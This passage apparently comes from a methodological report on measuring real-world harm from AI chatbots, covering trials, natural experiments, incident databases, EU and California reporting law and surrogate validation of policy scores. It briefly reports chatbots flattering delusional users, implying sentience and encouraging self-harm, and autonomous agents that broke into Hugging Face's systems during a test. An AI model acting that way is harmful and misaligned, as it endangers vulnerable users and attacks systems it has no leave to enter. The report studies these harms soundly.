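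2. Remove the 36 loneliest people from the treatment group and compare the groups again.
3. Put them back, remove the 36 least lonely, and compare once more.

The effect on people who would have finished in either group lies between the two answers, as long as being in the treatment group never caused anyone to leave. If scores follow a bell-shaped distribution, removing that share from one end moves the average by roughly 0.25 standard deviations, so the observed fall of 0.10 would be compatible with anything from a fall of 0.35 to a rise of 0.15. Adjusting for people's initial loneliness would narrow this range. The ends of the range are worst cases, since they require the surplus to consist entirely of the loneliest or the least lonely people.

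In their main analysis, Zhao and colleagues used the answers that people gave before dropping out, and assumed that the missing answers would have resembled those of similar people. They also ran an analysis that gave more weight to finishers who resembled the dropouts, and found effects of similar size and direction. Neither analysis can correct for reasons for leaving that the study didn't record.

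Another objection is that the published analysis differs from the registered plan, which was to compare loneliness at the end of the two weeks, adjusted for loneliness at the start. The published analysis combines every survey and adjusts for demographic characteristics instead. This change probably didn't create the effect, because the weighted analysis is close to the registered one and leaving out the demographics made little difference. But it may have made the effect significant. The follow-up used the simpler kind of analysis on 442 people and had a standard error of about 0.07. With a similar standard error, an effect of 0.10 would not have been significant.

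Participants also knew how long they had gone without AI, and may have expected to feel more connected afterwards. Only their reports of AI use can be compared with records. Two weeks after the break, the treatment group reported spending much less time using AI than the control group did (a difference of 0.43 standard deviations), but among the 326 people who shared their ChatGPT records, the groups did not differ significantly. The records came from fewer people and varied a lot, so they could have missed a real drop, but the mismatch is a reason for caution about the other self-reports. But if participants had wanted to please the researchers, they would probably have reported better moods as well, and they didn't.

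Finally, the trial left out anyone who would not stop for $40 a week. This probably excluded many people whose jobs depend on AI and many who rely on it emotionally, so the result could be too high or too low for users in general. Within the sample, loneliness fell more among people with older ChatGPT accounts, but the size of the fall was unrelated to their daily minutes of use.

The trial is reasonable evidence that a break from AI makes practical users slightly less lonely, but a single repetition could overturn that finding. A trial with one survey at the end and no adjustment for initial scores would need about 1,600 people in each group to reliably detect an effect of 0.10.

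### The effect on people who really stopped

The figure of 0.10 is an intention-to-treat effect, so it averages over people who broke the rules. To estimate the effect on those who kept them, divide by the difference that assignment made to behaviour:

effect on compliers = intention-to-treat effect / (share who stopped in the treatment group − share who stopped in the control group)

Of the 263 people in the treatment group who finished, 214 (81 percent) went the full two weeks without a recorded or admitted violation. If none of the controls gave up AI for two weeks, and people who broke the rules got no benefit from trying, the effect on compliers is about 0.10 / 0.81 = 0.12 standard deviations. This is a rough calculation, not a result the researchers report.

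If the 43 people who dropped out of the treatment group also went back to AI, only 70 percent complied, and the figure rises from 0.12 to 0.14. But 0.12 may also be too high, because a single message counted as a violation. Some of the 49 finishers who broke the rules may have used almost no AI and benefited from that.

The correction matters much more where few people use what they are offered. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) describes an experiment at the Chinese company Alibaba that randomized access to an AI assistant for customer-service staff. Many staff ignored it, and the estimated effects of using the assistant were about four times those of having access to it. The correction would also magnify an error in its assumptions about four times.

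### A loss without a faulty reply

Zhao and colleagues took away every use of AI assistants, from drafting emails to suggesting dinner, so their result describes AI use as a whole and can't show whether a particular reply, feature or model made anyone lonelier. Loneliness may arise without any faulty reply. If someone gets a perfect recipe from a chatbot instead of phoning a relative, the reply will pass every safety policy, but the two still won't have talked. A developer can't fix this by raising a policy score, though it might try a version that sometimes suggests asking a friend.

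Stopping also differs from never having started. Someone who has used ChatGPT for two years may have let friendships lapse that a two-week break won't restore, so the break could underestimate the long-term effect. They may also lose a useful tool before finding another way to do the same work, so the result could mix the long-term effect with the temporary difficulty of adjusting.

In the French trial, which takes the opposite approach, Fréget and colleagues planned to ask half of 10,000 adults to have a daily conversation about personal matters with an AI for 28 days, while the other half carried on as usual. Even if a fifth drop out, the trial can detect an effect of about 0.06 standard deviations. It also counts lunches and dinners eaten alone. A person's mood when answering affects this count less than it affects their answer to a question about loneliness. If the daily conversations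 reduce loneliness, that would not contradict the American result, because personal conversations may comfort people even if practical use keeps them apart.

### Holding a feature back

A developer can run a similar experiment inside its own product. Suppose it adds a memory feature that lets its chatbot recall a user's troubles from one week to the next. It could withhold the feature from a random 5 percent of users, called a holdout group, for six months. Or it could use a staged release, giving the feature to a random tenth of users, then to half, then to all, and comparing people who have it with people still waiting.

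Both designs depend on assigning the feature at random. If a developer starts with paying customers, or with one country, the groups may differ in ways that have nothing to do with the feature. The people without the feature also have to remain without it, and one group's use of the feature must not affect the other group. If the new version leads the lonely man to send a bitter message to his girlfriend, who is in the holdout group, her unhappiness will make the feature look safer than it is. In a staged release, the comparison also ends once the last users get the feature, which could be too soon to detect a harm that develops slowly.

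Deciding what to measure is harder. In the Alibaba experiment, using the assistant cut the time staff needed to identify a customer's problem by about 32 percent, and measures of customer satisfaction improved. But the rate at which customers contacted support again within three days hardly changed, which suggests that the assistant didn't resolve more of their problems. A company that looked only at satisfaction would have missed this. To detect loneliness or lost money, a company would have to ask a random sample of users in both groups, including those who had stopped using the product.

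Published experiments and natural experiments on language models from 2025 and 2026 seldom measure harm. Most study speed, productivity or what people write online.

### When pupils chose for themselves

One exception comes from Chinese schools. Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026), in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, followed 26,811 pupils in one county over 30 months, during which the share who had used generative AI rose from almost none to about 80 percent. Nobody assigned the pupils to use it. The researchers asked when each pupil had started, and compared changes in exam scores:

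effect = (adopters' score after − before) − (never-adopters' score after − before)

Economists call this a difference-in-differences. It removes the effect of any fixed difference between the groups, such as richer parents, and of anything that affects all pupils equally, such as a harder exam. It assumes parallel trends, meaning that without AI the adopters' scores would have changed by the same amount as the others'.

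Six months after pupils started using AI, their homework scores had risen by 18 percent of the average before adoption, and their time per assignment had fallen from 64 to 45 minutes. But their scores in monthly closed-book exams had fallen by 20 percent. Pupils who had used AI for two years or more scored 18 percent lower in the university entrance exam and 24 percent lower in the senior high school entrance exam. The AI's answers were mostly good, and the losses were mainly among pupils who finished their homework implausibly fast. AI users who spent as long on homework as non-users did about as well as them in exams.

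The main threat to this comparison is that something else may have changed when a pupil took up AI. A girl who loses interest in school might start using AI for her homework that same month, and her scores would have dropped anyway. According to the trade publication PPC Land, the two groups' scores had moved almost together before adoption, which is reassuring but doesn't rule out another change at the same time as adoption. Stronger evidence against this explanation is that falls of this size across all subjects are extremely rare among non-users, with only five cases in the whole sample. Lost interest could explain the result only if most of the county's pupils lost interest just as they took up AI. Scores also fell by about 23 percent in county-wide exams, so teachers setting different tests in different schools cannot explain the fall.

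The effect is so large that a second study is still needed. A fall of 20 percent is 1.4 standard deviations, which is enormous for education research, although Strömberg and colleagues note that averaging across subjects makes scores vary less and that the effect within a single subject is about half as large. Pupils reported for themselves when they had started using AI, sometimes years later, and by the end the only comparison group was the fifth of pupils who had never used it. The researchers calculate that AI had lowered the county's average score by 9.9 percent by June 2025. If so, the county's results in the provincial entrance exams should have fallen relative to those of counties where AI spread more slowly, which other researchers could check.

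### Outages, bans and retired models

Access sometimes changes for reasons unrelated to the users. *When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (He, 2026) examines 21 ChatGPT outages in 2023 and 2024 that occurred during American stock-market hours. It compares trading in each five-minute interval with trading in the same interval on the previous five trading days. During the outages, trading by individual investors fell by 5.6 percent and share prices became about 9 percent less volatile. The paper concludes that ChatGPT leads investors to make similar trades and so makes the market less stable.

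This design works only if the timing of the outages is unrelated to the market. If bad economic news sent so many investors to ChatGPT that it crashed, the news would affect both trading and access. The fall in trading remained when He excluded days with major economic announcements or news about the company. If some investors switched to another chatbot, the estimate would be too small. More volatility could harm society, but without records of individual accounts the study can't show who lost money. Short outages are also useless for studying loneliness, because friendships rarely change within a few hours.

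Bans last longer. Italy blocked ChatGPT in 2023, and *Beyond Code* (2025) compared software developers there with developers in France and Portugal. It found an immediate 8.7 percent drop in the Italian developers' productivity. The comparison assumes that, without the ban, their productivity would have changed in the same way as that of the other developers. Some Italians got around the ban with a virtual private network, which hides a user's location. If 30 percent of the Italian developers had done so, the drop among those who lost access would have been about 8.7 / 0.7 = 12.4 percent. The paper measured only work, but the same comparison could have measured calls to crisis lines.

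A launch can also serve as the event. If AI replaces questions to other people, requests for information on Reddit should have fallen after ChatGPT appeared. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) finds no fall in the first six months. This is only weak evidence against the displacement explanation, because few people used ChatGPT that early and asking strangers on Reddit differs from asking relatives or colleagues. The study does not attribute changes in 2024 and 2025 to ChatGPT. By then search engines were summarizing answers, which gives people less reason to visit Reddit, but also showing Reddit threads more prominently, which gives them more reason to visit.

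The date recorded as the start of use may be wrong. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) identified 3,451 users of Replika, a companion chatbot, and collected what they wrote on Reddit in the year before and the year after their first post in a Replika forum. If someone had used Replika for six months before posting, those months would be counted as time before use began.

Companion apps provide the most direct evidence of distress, but the distress is about losing the chatbot. In 2023, Replika removed erotic role-play without warning. According to *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026), the share of posts about mental health in the Replika forum then rose from 0.13 to 0.65 percent. The original study, *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024), found such posts with a list of words and phrases. When the researchers read 100 posts related to serious mental-health effects, 34 explicitly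 described a struggle, and 32 blamed changes in Replika. The percentages are of posts, not users, so the share would also rise if contented users posted less that week. Still, posts that blame the update for the user's distress are better evidence of a cause than the timing alone.

Researchers could have used the retirement of GPT-4o to test whether a flattering model harms its users. OpenAI replaced it as ChatGPT's default in August 2025, then temporarily restored it for paying users after protests. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) documents posts from users who mourned it as a friend, but people who felt better without it had little reason to post. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports that no earlier published study had used measurements to test the claims behind the protests. Researchers would have needed loneliness scores from GPT-4o users before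 and after the switch, and from users of an unaffected chatbot over the same weeks.

Character.AI's ban on open-ended chats for under-18s allows another comparison. The company first limited them to two hours a day, then reduced the limit until the ban took full effect by 25 November (Fortune, 2025). Researchers could compare changes in emergency visits for self-harm among 17-year-old users with changes among 18-year-olds, who kept their access. Imperfect age checks and teenagers moving to other apps would weaken the comparison. A rise in visits would also be hard to interpret. KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids* describes a bioethicist's fear that the ban itself could put some teenagers at risk of suicide, and in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) users describe teenagers turning to these apps for comfort in hard moments. Visits might rise in December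 because teenagers had lost that comfort, then fall by the following summer because they had stopped depending on it. A study would need to follow both age groups long enough to detect both changes.

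## Collecting and interpreting incident reports

No trial described so far was large enough to detect a harm that affects one user in 10,000. An incident report starts from a case of such harm, in which someone has fallen ill, lost money or died, and someone suspects that an AI system contributed. Reports can reveal harms that no researcher thought to look for, but they cover only the cases that people notice and choose to report.

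### From an event to a record

Suppose a man with bipolar disorder asks a chatbot whether he still needs his medication. The chatbot praises him for questioning his doctors, he stops taking his tablets, and two weeks later he is in hospital. His case reaches a public database only if several people act:

1. Someone connects the illness with the chatbot. Here, his sister finds the conversation on his laptop.
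2. Someone makes the case public, usually by telling a journalist.
3. Someone submits the article to a database, or software collects it.
4. An editor checks that the case fits the database's definition of an incident and records the date, the system, its developer and the people harmed.
5. The editor merges duplicates, since a dozen newspapers may have covered the same case.
6. A researcher who uses the database later decides what kind of harm it was and what went wrong.

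Most cases of harm never reach an incident database. If families link 20 percent of cases to a language model, journalists write about 5 percent of those, and half of the articles reach a database, 1,000 hospital admissions caused by language models will produce 1,000 × 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 5 records.

Three public collections supply most of the data for research:

| Collection | How an event gets in | What counts as an incident |
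|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | People submit it and reviewers check it | A single event |
| AIAAIC repository | People submit it and reviewers check it | A sudden event that becomes public |
| OECD AI Incidents Monitor | Software collects it from the world's news | A broader range of events |

Duplicates are a bigger danger when reports are collected automatically. If the software fails to recognise that two articles describe the same event, it will count a famous case several times and an obscure one once. Combining collections can also count events twice. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) explains that MIT's AI Risk Repository adds its own labels to incidents from the AI Incident Database, so the two totals include many of the same events.

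The overlap between two separate collections can be useful, however, because it gives a rough idea of how many cases both have missed:

estimated total = (cases in the first × cases in the second) / cases in both

If one database has 200 cases, another has 150, and 60 appear in both, the estimated total is 200 × 150 / 60, or 500 cases. The two databases together contain 290, so about 210 are missing from both. This assumes that being in one database makes a case no more likely to be in the other. But both rely heavily on the news, so they tend to contain the same well-publicized cases, and the true total is probably higher.

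Judging whether a model caused the reported harm is harder than removing duplicate reports. Doctors who assess a suspected side effect of a drug ask whether it began after the patient took the drug, whether it faded when the patient stopped, and what else could explain it. A chat transcript helps establish the order of events, but a man who gave up his tablets after talking to a chatbot may have already decided to do so and used the chatbot to find agreement. News reports seldom settle such questions.

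### What 499 incidents contain

Li and colleagues combined the AI Incident Database with the AIAAIC repository and kept the 499 incidents in which they judged a generative AI system to be at fault. They left out the OECD monitor because it collects incidents automatically and defines them more broadly. Two researchers trained together on a tenth of the incidents, coded the rest independently, and discussed every disagreement. They recorded up to two harms for each incident and every failure that contributed to it.

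Malicious use, such as fraud or faked pornography, contributed to 198 of the 499 incidents, which helps explain why most incidents harmed people who had not used the system. The most common harm was impersonation or identity theft, with 108 incidents, followed by political manipulation, with 95. The researchers recorded five incidents involving loss of life, five involving emotional distress, and one each involving self-harm, addiction and over-reliance.

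The single case of over-reliance is weak evidence of how common the problem is, because both databases define an incident as one event and so tend to miss harms that build up slowly. The figures are also counts of incidents rather than people, so a fake recording of a politician that a million voters hear counts once, as does a fraud against one company. The study therefore doesn't show what share of the people harmed by generative AI had never used it.

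Much of the malicious use also involved systems other than language models. Malicious use was the most common failure for systems that produce images, audio or video. Systems that produce text accounted for 219 incidents, the largest group, and these often involved hallucination, in which a model presents false information as fact. A text chatbot developer who applied the overall figures to their own product would overestimate the importance of deepfakes.

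Some harms required mistakes by both the model and the user. When AI-generated falsehoods ended up in court, Li and colleagues recorded both the model's hallucination and the user's failure to check it. Scoring the model's outputs could detect the hallucination but could not show how often lawyers check their sources.

In an earlier analysis of 639 incidents involving AI of all kinds, Velázquez and colleagues (2024) found the opposite pattern, with the vast majority harming the person using the system. Li and colleagues interpret the contrast as a sign that generative AI causes harm differently. They may be right, but Velázquez and colleagues used language models to classify incidents, while Li and colleagues did so by hand and assumed the worst in unclear cases. Having both teams code the same hundred incidents would show how much of the contrast comes from the method.

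Li and colleagues warn that their data probably don't represent the range or frequency of real harms. Companies have little reason to publicize problems they find during development, and people who use AI at work or university without permission tend to hide it. The researchers also treat the links between failures and harms as correlations, because public reports rarely contain enough information to establish a cause.

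### What companies must report

A legal duty to report incidents could reveal cases that never reach the news. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) reports that only China and the European Union had adopted such duties for general-purpose AI as of July 2025.

The EU's AI Act contains two reporting duties. One covers general-purpose models "with systemic risk", the most capable ones. Their developers must track, document and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay", as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains. This duty has applied since 2 August 2025, according to the consolidated law in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. The European Commission has said that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which may make companies more willing to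 file.

The other duty concerns high-risk systems, such as those that employers use to choose between job applicants. The EU AI Act's *Article 73* sets the deadlines, counted from when the company becomes aware of the incident:

| Incident | Latest time to report |
|---|---|
| Most serious incidents | 15 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| A widespread infringement, or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |

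A company must report once it has established a causal link or "the reasonable likelihood of such a link". For a death, a suspected link is enough. This low threshold suits an early warning system, but it means the number of reports will not equal the number of harms AI caused.

As of December 2026, this second duty does not bind anyone in practice, because no systems count as high-risk yet. *Article 73* was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. Those rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, gives these later dates for the reporting duty as well.

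Many of the harms in earlier sections would fall outside both duties. The Act's definition of a serious incident (quoted in DLA Piper, 2025) covers death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. A breakup or a year of mild loneliness would not qualify, though a psychotic episode might if someone told the company about it.

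Tech Policy Press' *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* argues that the Commission's draft guidance on high-risk systems has another gap. The guidance assumes that one system fails once and causes one harm, but several systems may interact and cause damage that builds up over many occasions.

A case from July 2026 tested the existing reporting duty. On 16 July, Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*). Five days later, OpenAI disclosed that the attack had come from agents built on two of its own models, which had acted unexpectedly during an internal test. OpenAI also informed the EU's AI Office. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, argue that the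 Act required a report in this case but may not in future ones.

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by November the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. These questions suggest that the Commission could not get a reliable count from the reports it had received.

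California passed two reporting laws in 2025. Senate Bill 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of frontier models (the most advanced general-purpose ones) to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The law applies to events such as a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury, so it would not cover most harms to individual users. Senate Bill 243 covers companion chatbots. As passed, it requires their operators to report each year, starting in July 2027, how often they referred users to crisis services. Because this figure counts referrals rather than harm, an operator that got better at recognising suicidal users would report a higher number even if fewer people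 came to harm.

### Nineteen people with delusions

Public reports usually condense months of conversation into a few paragraphs. For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) obtained the conversations themselves, 391,562 messages from 19 people. The users or their relatives had reported psychological harm, and many came from a support group. One participant died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

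The study is a case series, meaning it describes in detail people chosen because something had happened to them. The researchers excluded logs without signs of delusion, which is why all 19 users in the study had delusional conversations.

The team read samples of the logs, listed 28 features to look for and had a Google model, Gemini 3 Flash, label every message. Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5 percent of their messages. The chatbot described the user or their ideas as very important in 37.5 percent of its replies and implied that it was sentient in 21.2 percent. About half the logs involved pseudoscientific discoveries, such as faster-than-light travel. One user began by writing fiction with the chatbot and came to believe that it was a conscious version of a character.

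The order of the messages gives some idea of how these beliefs grew. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express it within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply that it was sentient. When either side expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. Moore and colleagues describe these results as correlations. Romance may have kept people talking, or people who were going to talk for longer anyway may have been more likely to turn romantic.

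The chatbots' responses to people in crisis are disturbing even without a comparison group. The researchers confirmed 69 messages in which users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or referred the user to outside help in 56.4 percent of these, but encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9 percent. For the 82 messages in which users expressed violent thoughts, the paper gives two different rates at which the chatbot encouraged violence, a third in one place and 17 percent in another.

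These counts depended on checking by hand. Gemini had flagged 133 messages as violent, and people confirmed only 82. Across all 28 features, Gemini's labels agreed with the human majority (κ = 0.57) nearly as well as the humans agreed with one another (0.61). But its labels agreed with people's little better than chance (κ = 0.08) on whether the chatbot claimed abilities it lacked.

The case series can't show how often chatbots contribute to delusions, because nobody knows how many users the 19 represent. It also can't show which features of the conversations are dangerous. Chatbots may claim to be sentient just as often in months of conversation with people who never become delusional. Comparing the 19 with equally heavy users who stayed well would help answer that. Similarly, 81 percent of the conversations whose model the researchers could identify were with GPT-4o, but it was ChatGPT's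 default for much of the period, so this doesn't show that it was more dangerous than other models.

Still, unlike the anonymous samples in Anthropic's studies, the logs follow the same person through many conversations and include some cases in which journalists corroborated the real-life events. A developer could use these sequences of conversations to build longer and more realistic tests.

### Adding up complaints about one system

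A collection of news stories covers many different AI systems, so it's hard to tell from it whether one particular chatbot has become more dangerous. Dai and colleagues propose collecting complaints about a single system from the people it affects. They call this aggregated individual reporting, and it has three parts:

1. People affected by the system report particular experiences. They might include a user's relatives as well as the user.
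2. An administrator combines the reports over time and looks for patterns.
3. Certain patterns trigger action, such as an investigation or a return to an earlier version of the model.

The idea borrows from VAERS, the system Americans use to report possible side effects of vaccines. One report of a heart problem after a vaccination is weak evidence that the vaccine caused it, because people also develop heart problems for other reasons. Analysts therefore look for problems that are reported more often than expected after a particular vaccine, then investigate them. After doctors noticed cases of myocarditis (inflammation of the heart) following COVID-19 vaccination, an analysis of VAERS reports helped show that the added risk was concentrated in younger men. Dai and colleagues argue that analysts would have found this sooner if they had broken the reports down by age and sex from the start.

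ChatGPT users have already carried out an informal version of this process. In April 2025, people posted examples of an updated GPT-4o endorsing conspiracy theories and encouraging users to stop taking their medication. OpenAI withdrew the update about a week after releasing it. Around the same time, people on Reddit described relatives with spiritual delusions that seemed to involve ChatGPT, but these posts led to no comparable response. Dai and colleagues suggest that the delusions were harder to fix than a bad update. They also suggest that likes and reposts on Twitter had made it obvious that the update's flattery affected many users, while the Reddit threads read as separate personal stories.

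Collecting complaints is not enough if nobody analyses them together. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau forwards complaints to the banks concerned, which must reply to each customer. Dai and colleagues know of no case in which the bureau's complaint database as a whole led to further enforcement or legislation, even though academics have found troubling patterns in it.

It also matters who runs the reporting system. OpenAI could compare complaints about ChatGPT with the dates of its updates and withdraw a faulty version at once, but it could keep embarrassing findings to itself. An independent group could publish them, but would know less about the product and might run out of money. Either would have to deal with false reports and people who never complain. As of June 2025, Dai and colleagues knew of no such system in mainstream use for AI.

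### The reporting odds ratio

Drug-safety analysts often lack reliable figures for how many people took a drug. They can still ask whether a particular problem makes up an unusually large part of the complaints about it. The same method could be applied to an invented set of complaints about chatbots:

| | Reports of delusions | All other reports |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A | a = 20 | b = 400 |
| Other chatbots | c = 50 | d = 2,000 |

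reporting odds ratio = (a/b) / (c/d) = (20/400) / (50/2,000) = 0.05 / 0.025 = 2

Relative to other complaints, delusions come up twice as often for chatbot A as for its competitors. The approximate 95 percent interval is

ratio × e^(±1.96 × √(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d))

which runs from 1.2 to 3.4 here. An analyst would probably investigate, because the whole interval lies above 1.

The ratio stays at 2 if chatbot A doubles its number of users and nothing else changes, because a and b both double. It also stays at 2 if people become three times as likely to report delusions involving any chatbot, because a and c both triple.

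Now suppose a newspaper publishes a long article about chatbot A and delusions. No more users become delusional than before, but their families recognise what is happening and three times as many report it. The ratio becomes

(60/400) / (50/2,000) = 6

The interval now runs from 4.1 to 8.9. Publicity has tripled the apparent signal and made it look more certain, because the formula accounts for random variation but not for a change in who reports.

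Unrelated complaints can hide a real problem. If an unpopular redesign of chatbot A raises other complaints from 400 to 1,200 while reports of delusions stay at 20, the ratio falls to 0.67. Chatbot A then looks safer than its competitors, although just as many of its users are becoming delusional.

Analysts can check for the effect of publicity by recording when each harm began as well as when someone reported it. If most of the new reports describe delusions that started long before the article, the article probably prompted people to report old cases. Even if publicity doesn't explain a high ratio, the ratio is only a reason to investigate further. It doesn't measure a user's risk, because the calculation includes neither the number of users nor the number of unreported cases.

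### Why reports double

The number of reports about a harm depends on three things:

reports = number of users × cases per user × share of cases reported

Doubling any one of them doubles the reports, as in this invented example:

| | Users | Cases per million users | Share reported | Total cases | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 10 million | 100 | 10% | 1,000 | 100 |
| The chatbot becomes more dangerous | 10 million | 200 | 10% | 2,000 | 200 |
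| More people use it | 20 million | 100 | 10% | 2,000 | 200 |
| People report more | 10 million | 100 | 20% | 1,000 | 200 |

If reports double because the number of users has doubled, twice as many people suffer harm. That matters to a hospital planning its services, but each user's risk is unchanged. If reports double only because people report a larger share of cases, harm hasn't increased. In practice, these causes combine. When the number of users and the share of cases reported each rise by 41 percent, reports roughly double even though the risk to each user is the same.

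"Cases" here means harms that people connect with the chatbot. Some of these would have happened without it, so even a complete count would not equal the harm the chatbot caused.

Companies can supply the number of users, but the share of cases that get reported is harder to find. An independent list of cases can help researchers estimate it. For example, if hospitals asked all new psychiatric patients about chatbots and identified 40 relevant cases, researchers could check how many of those also appeared in the reporting system. If four did, that would suggest that about 10 percent of such cases get reported. Repeating the check a year later could show whether that share had changed, but with only 40 cases it would detect only a large change.

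### When the victim never used the model

When someone misuses a language model, different people hold different parts of the evidence, and they may never meet. Suppose a criminal uses a chatbot to write an email that tricks a hospital employee into giving away a password, then uses the password to steal patients' records. The developer may have a record of the request but doesn't know whether anyone fell for the email. The hospital knows about the theft but can't tell who or what wrote the email.

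Evidence of the loss therefore has to come from outside the chatbot:

- Many companies must tell a regulator when someone steals personal data. Their breach reports can establish that the theft occurred and how many people it affected, but often not which tools the thief used.
- Banks and police receive reports of fraud, often with the amount lost. Victims who are ashamed or don't realise they were deceived will be missing.
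- AI laboratories publish threat reports about accounts that they have caught and banned. These can show what someone asked a model to do, but the laboratory chooses which cases to publish, and a laboratory that hires more investigators will find more cases even if misuse hasn't grown.

The strongest evidence that a model was used in an attack is a match between the developer's logs and what the victim received. If the logs contain the exact text of an email sent to a hospital, and the criminal requested it an hour before the hospital received it, the model almost certainly wrote it. Without such a match, investigators may have to infer the use of AI from the speed of an attack or the style of a message. Both are weak evidence, since criminals used automated tools and wrote good emails before chatbots existed.

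Faked video is easier to recognise as AI-generated than a well-written email. This may be one reason deepfakes dominate the malicious cases that Li and colleagues collected. Fraud committed with AI-written text may be recorded as ordinary fraud.

Even when an attacker clearly used AI, it may not be known which model they used. Hugging Face could tell that an AI agent had attacked it, but the public learned whose models were responsible only when OpenAI disclosed that they were its own. If a criminal runs a downloaded model on a private computer, the developer has no log of what it was used for. When Li and colleagues could identify the tool used to make faked nude images, it was built on an openly available model such as Stable Diffusion.

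A criminal who used a model might have succeeded without it, so identifying the model doesn't show how much harm it caused. To estimate that harm, investigators would need to know how many attacks the same criminals could have carried out without the model, and how many of those would have succeeded.

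## Testing whether policy scores track harm

Scoring a model's outputs takes days, while following users, running trials and collecting incident reports take months. If the score rose and fell with harm, a developer could skip much of the slower work. Medical researchers often want a similar shortcut and have worked out what evidence would justify it.

### What a surrogate has to predict

When hospitals began monitoring heart rhythms in the late 1960s, doctors saw that many heart patients had extra heartbeats, which they suspected could lead to a fatal rhythm. According to *Diagnostic and prognostic significance of premature ventricular complexes*, doctors treated the extra beats for two decades without evidence that the treatment helped.

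The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested the practice. Researchers gave 755 heart-attack survivors with frequent extra beats one of two drugs that suppress them, and gave 743 others a placebo. They stopped the trial early, after following patients for an average of ten months. The drugs succeeded at reducing extra beats, but *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* reports that patients who took them had 3.6 times the placebo group's risk of dying from a disturbed rhythm and 2.5 times its risk of dying from any cause.

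The extra heartbeats were a surrogate measure that nobody had validated. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* asks for evidence that individuals with worse surrogate measurements have worse outcomes, and for evidence across trials that treatments that improve the surrogate also improve the outcome to a matching degree. Extra beats could predict death because they are a sign of a damaged heart, even if suppressing them saves nobody. *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment and reimbursement of treatments* explains that the bodies that decide which treatments a health system pays for give the most weight to evidence from trials.

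For a chatbot, the violation rate is the surrogate and a new version is the treatment. A developer could validate the score like this:

1. Randomly assign users to the old version or the new one.
2. Score a sample of each version's outputs.
3. Measure harm in both groups after, say, six months.
4. Repeat with many pairs of versions and fit a line:

change in harm = a + b × change in violation rate + error

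With a good surrogate, b is positive, a is close to zero and the errors are small. If a is far from zero, harm changes even between versions with the same score.

The statistician Ross Prentice gave the first formal definition of a surrogate. It requires, roughly, that a treatment affect the outcome only through the surrogate. A policy score would fail this test if a new chatbot version kept people up later at night without breaking any rule. *Statistical validation of surrogate outcome measures* (Buyse, 2011) suggests that the definition may have made researchers too pessimistic about whether any measure could qualify. A developer might accept a score that usually identifies the less harmful of two versions.

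Even that would take many versions to establish. With only three, a score unrelated to harm would still rank them in order of harm one time in six by chance. Successive versions also tend to improve in several ways at once, so the score and the outcome can both get better without being connected.

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) shows that results from a few models can be misleading. Two tests of AI agents' safety had a rank correlation of −0.64 across seven models, which suggested a trade-off, but the correlation across 18 models was +0.02. The seven-model result was little evidence of a trade-off, since its 95 percent interval runs from roughly −0.94 to 0.22. The comparison also shows that two tests meant to measure safety can rank the same models quite differently, in which case they can't both closely track the same harm.

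*PROXIMA* (2026) reports a check of Netflix's surrogate against 1,098 test arms from 200 randomized experiments. Predictions from 14 days of data agreed with 63-day outcomes 95 percent of the time, and 79 percent of the launches that the surrogate supported were good decisions. No AI developer seems to have published a comparable test of a policy score against harm.

### A million conversations

Suppose a grader labels every one of a million conversations correctly, and researchers also know which ones led to harm:

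| | Conversations | Harms | Risk per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations | 1,000 | 50 | 5% |
| Compliant | 999,000 | 450 | 0.045% |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 500 | 0.05% |

A violation carries about 111 times the risk of a compliant conversation, yet 90 percent of the harm follows compliant conversations.

The policy score is very useful for ranking outputs. A safety team with time to read 1,000 conversations would find 50 harms among the violations, but probably one or none in a random sample of the rest. The score is a poor guide to total harm, however. Counting only the harms that follow violations would miss nine in ten, and eliminating every violation would raise the score from 99.9 to 100 percent while leaving about 450 people harmed.

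The score can improve while harm increases. Suppose a new version halves violations from 1,000 to 500 but flatters people a little more, in ways the policy allows, and this raises the risk of harm in compliant conversations by a tenth. Harms after violations fall from 50 to 25, but harms after compliant conversations rise from 450 to about 495, so the total rises from 500 to about 520.

So far the chatbot has caused all 500 harms. Real data would contain losses, such as breakups and hospital admissions, and some of those would have happened anyway. If that background risk is the same in every conversation, it changes who is responsible for what:

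| Losses per million conversations without the chatbot | Caused by violations | Caused by compliant conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 450 |
| 400 | about 50 | about 50 |
| 450 | about 50 | almost none |

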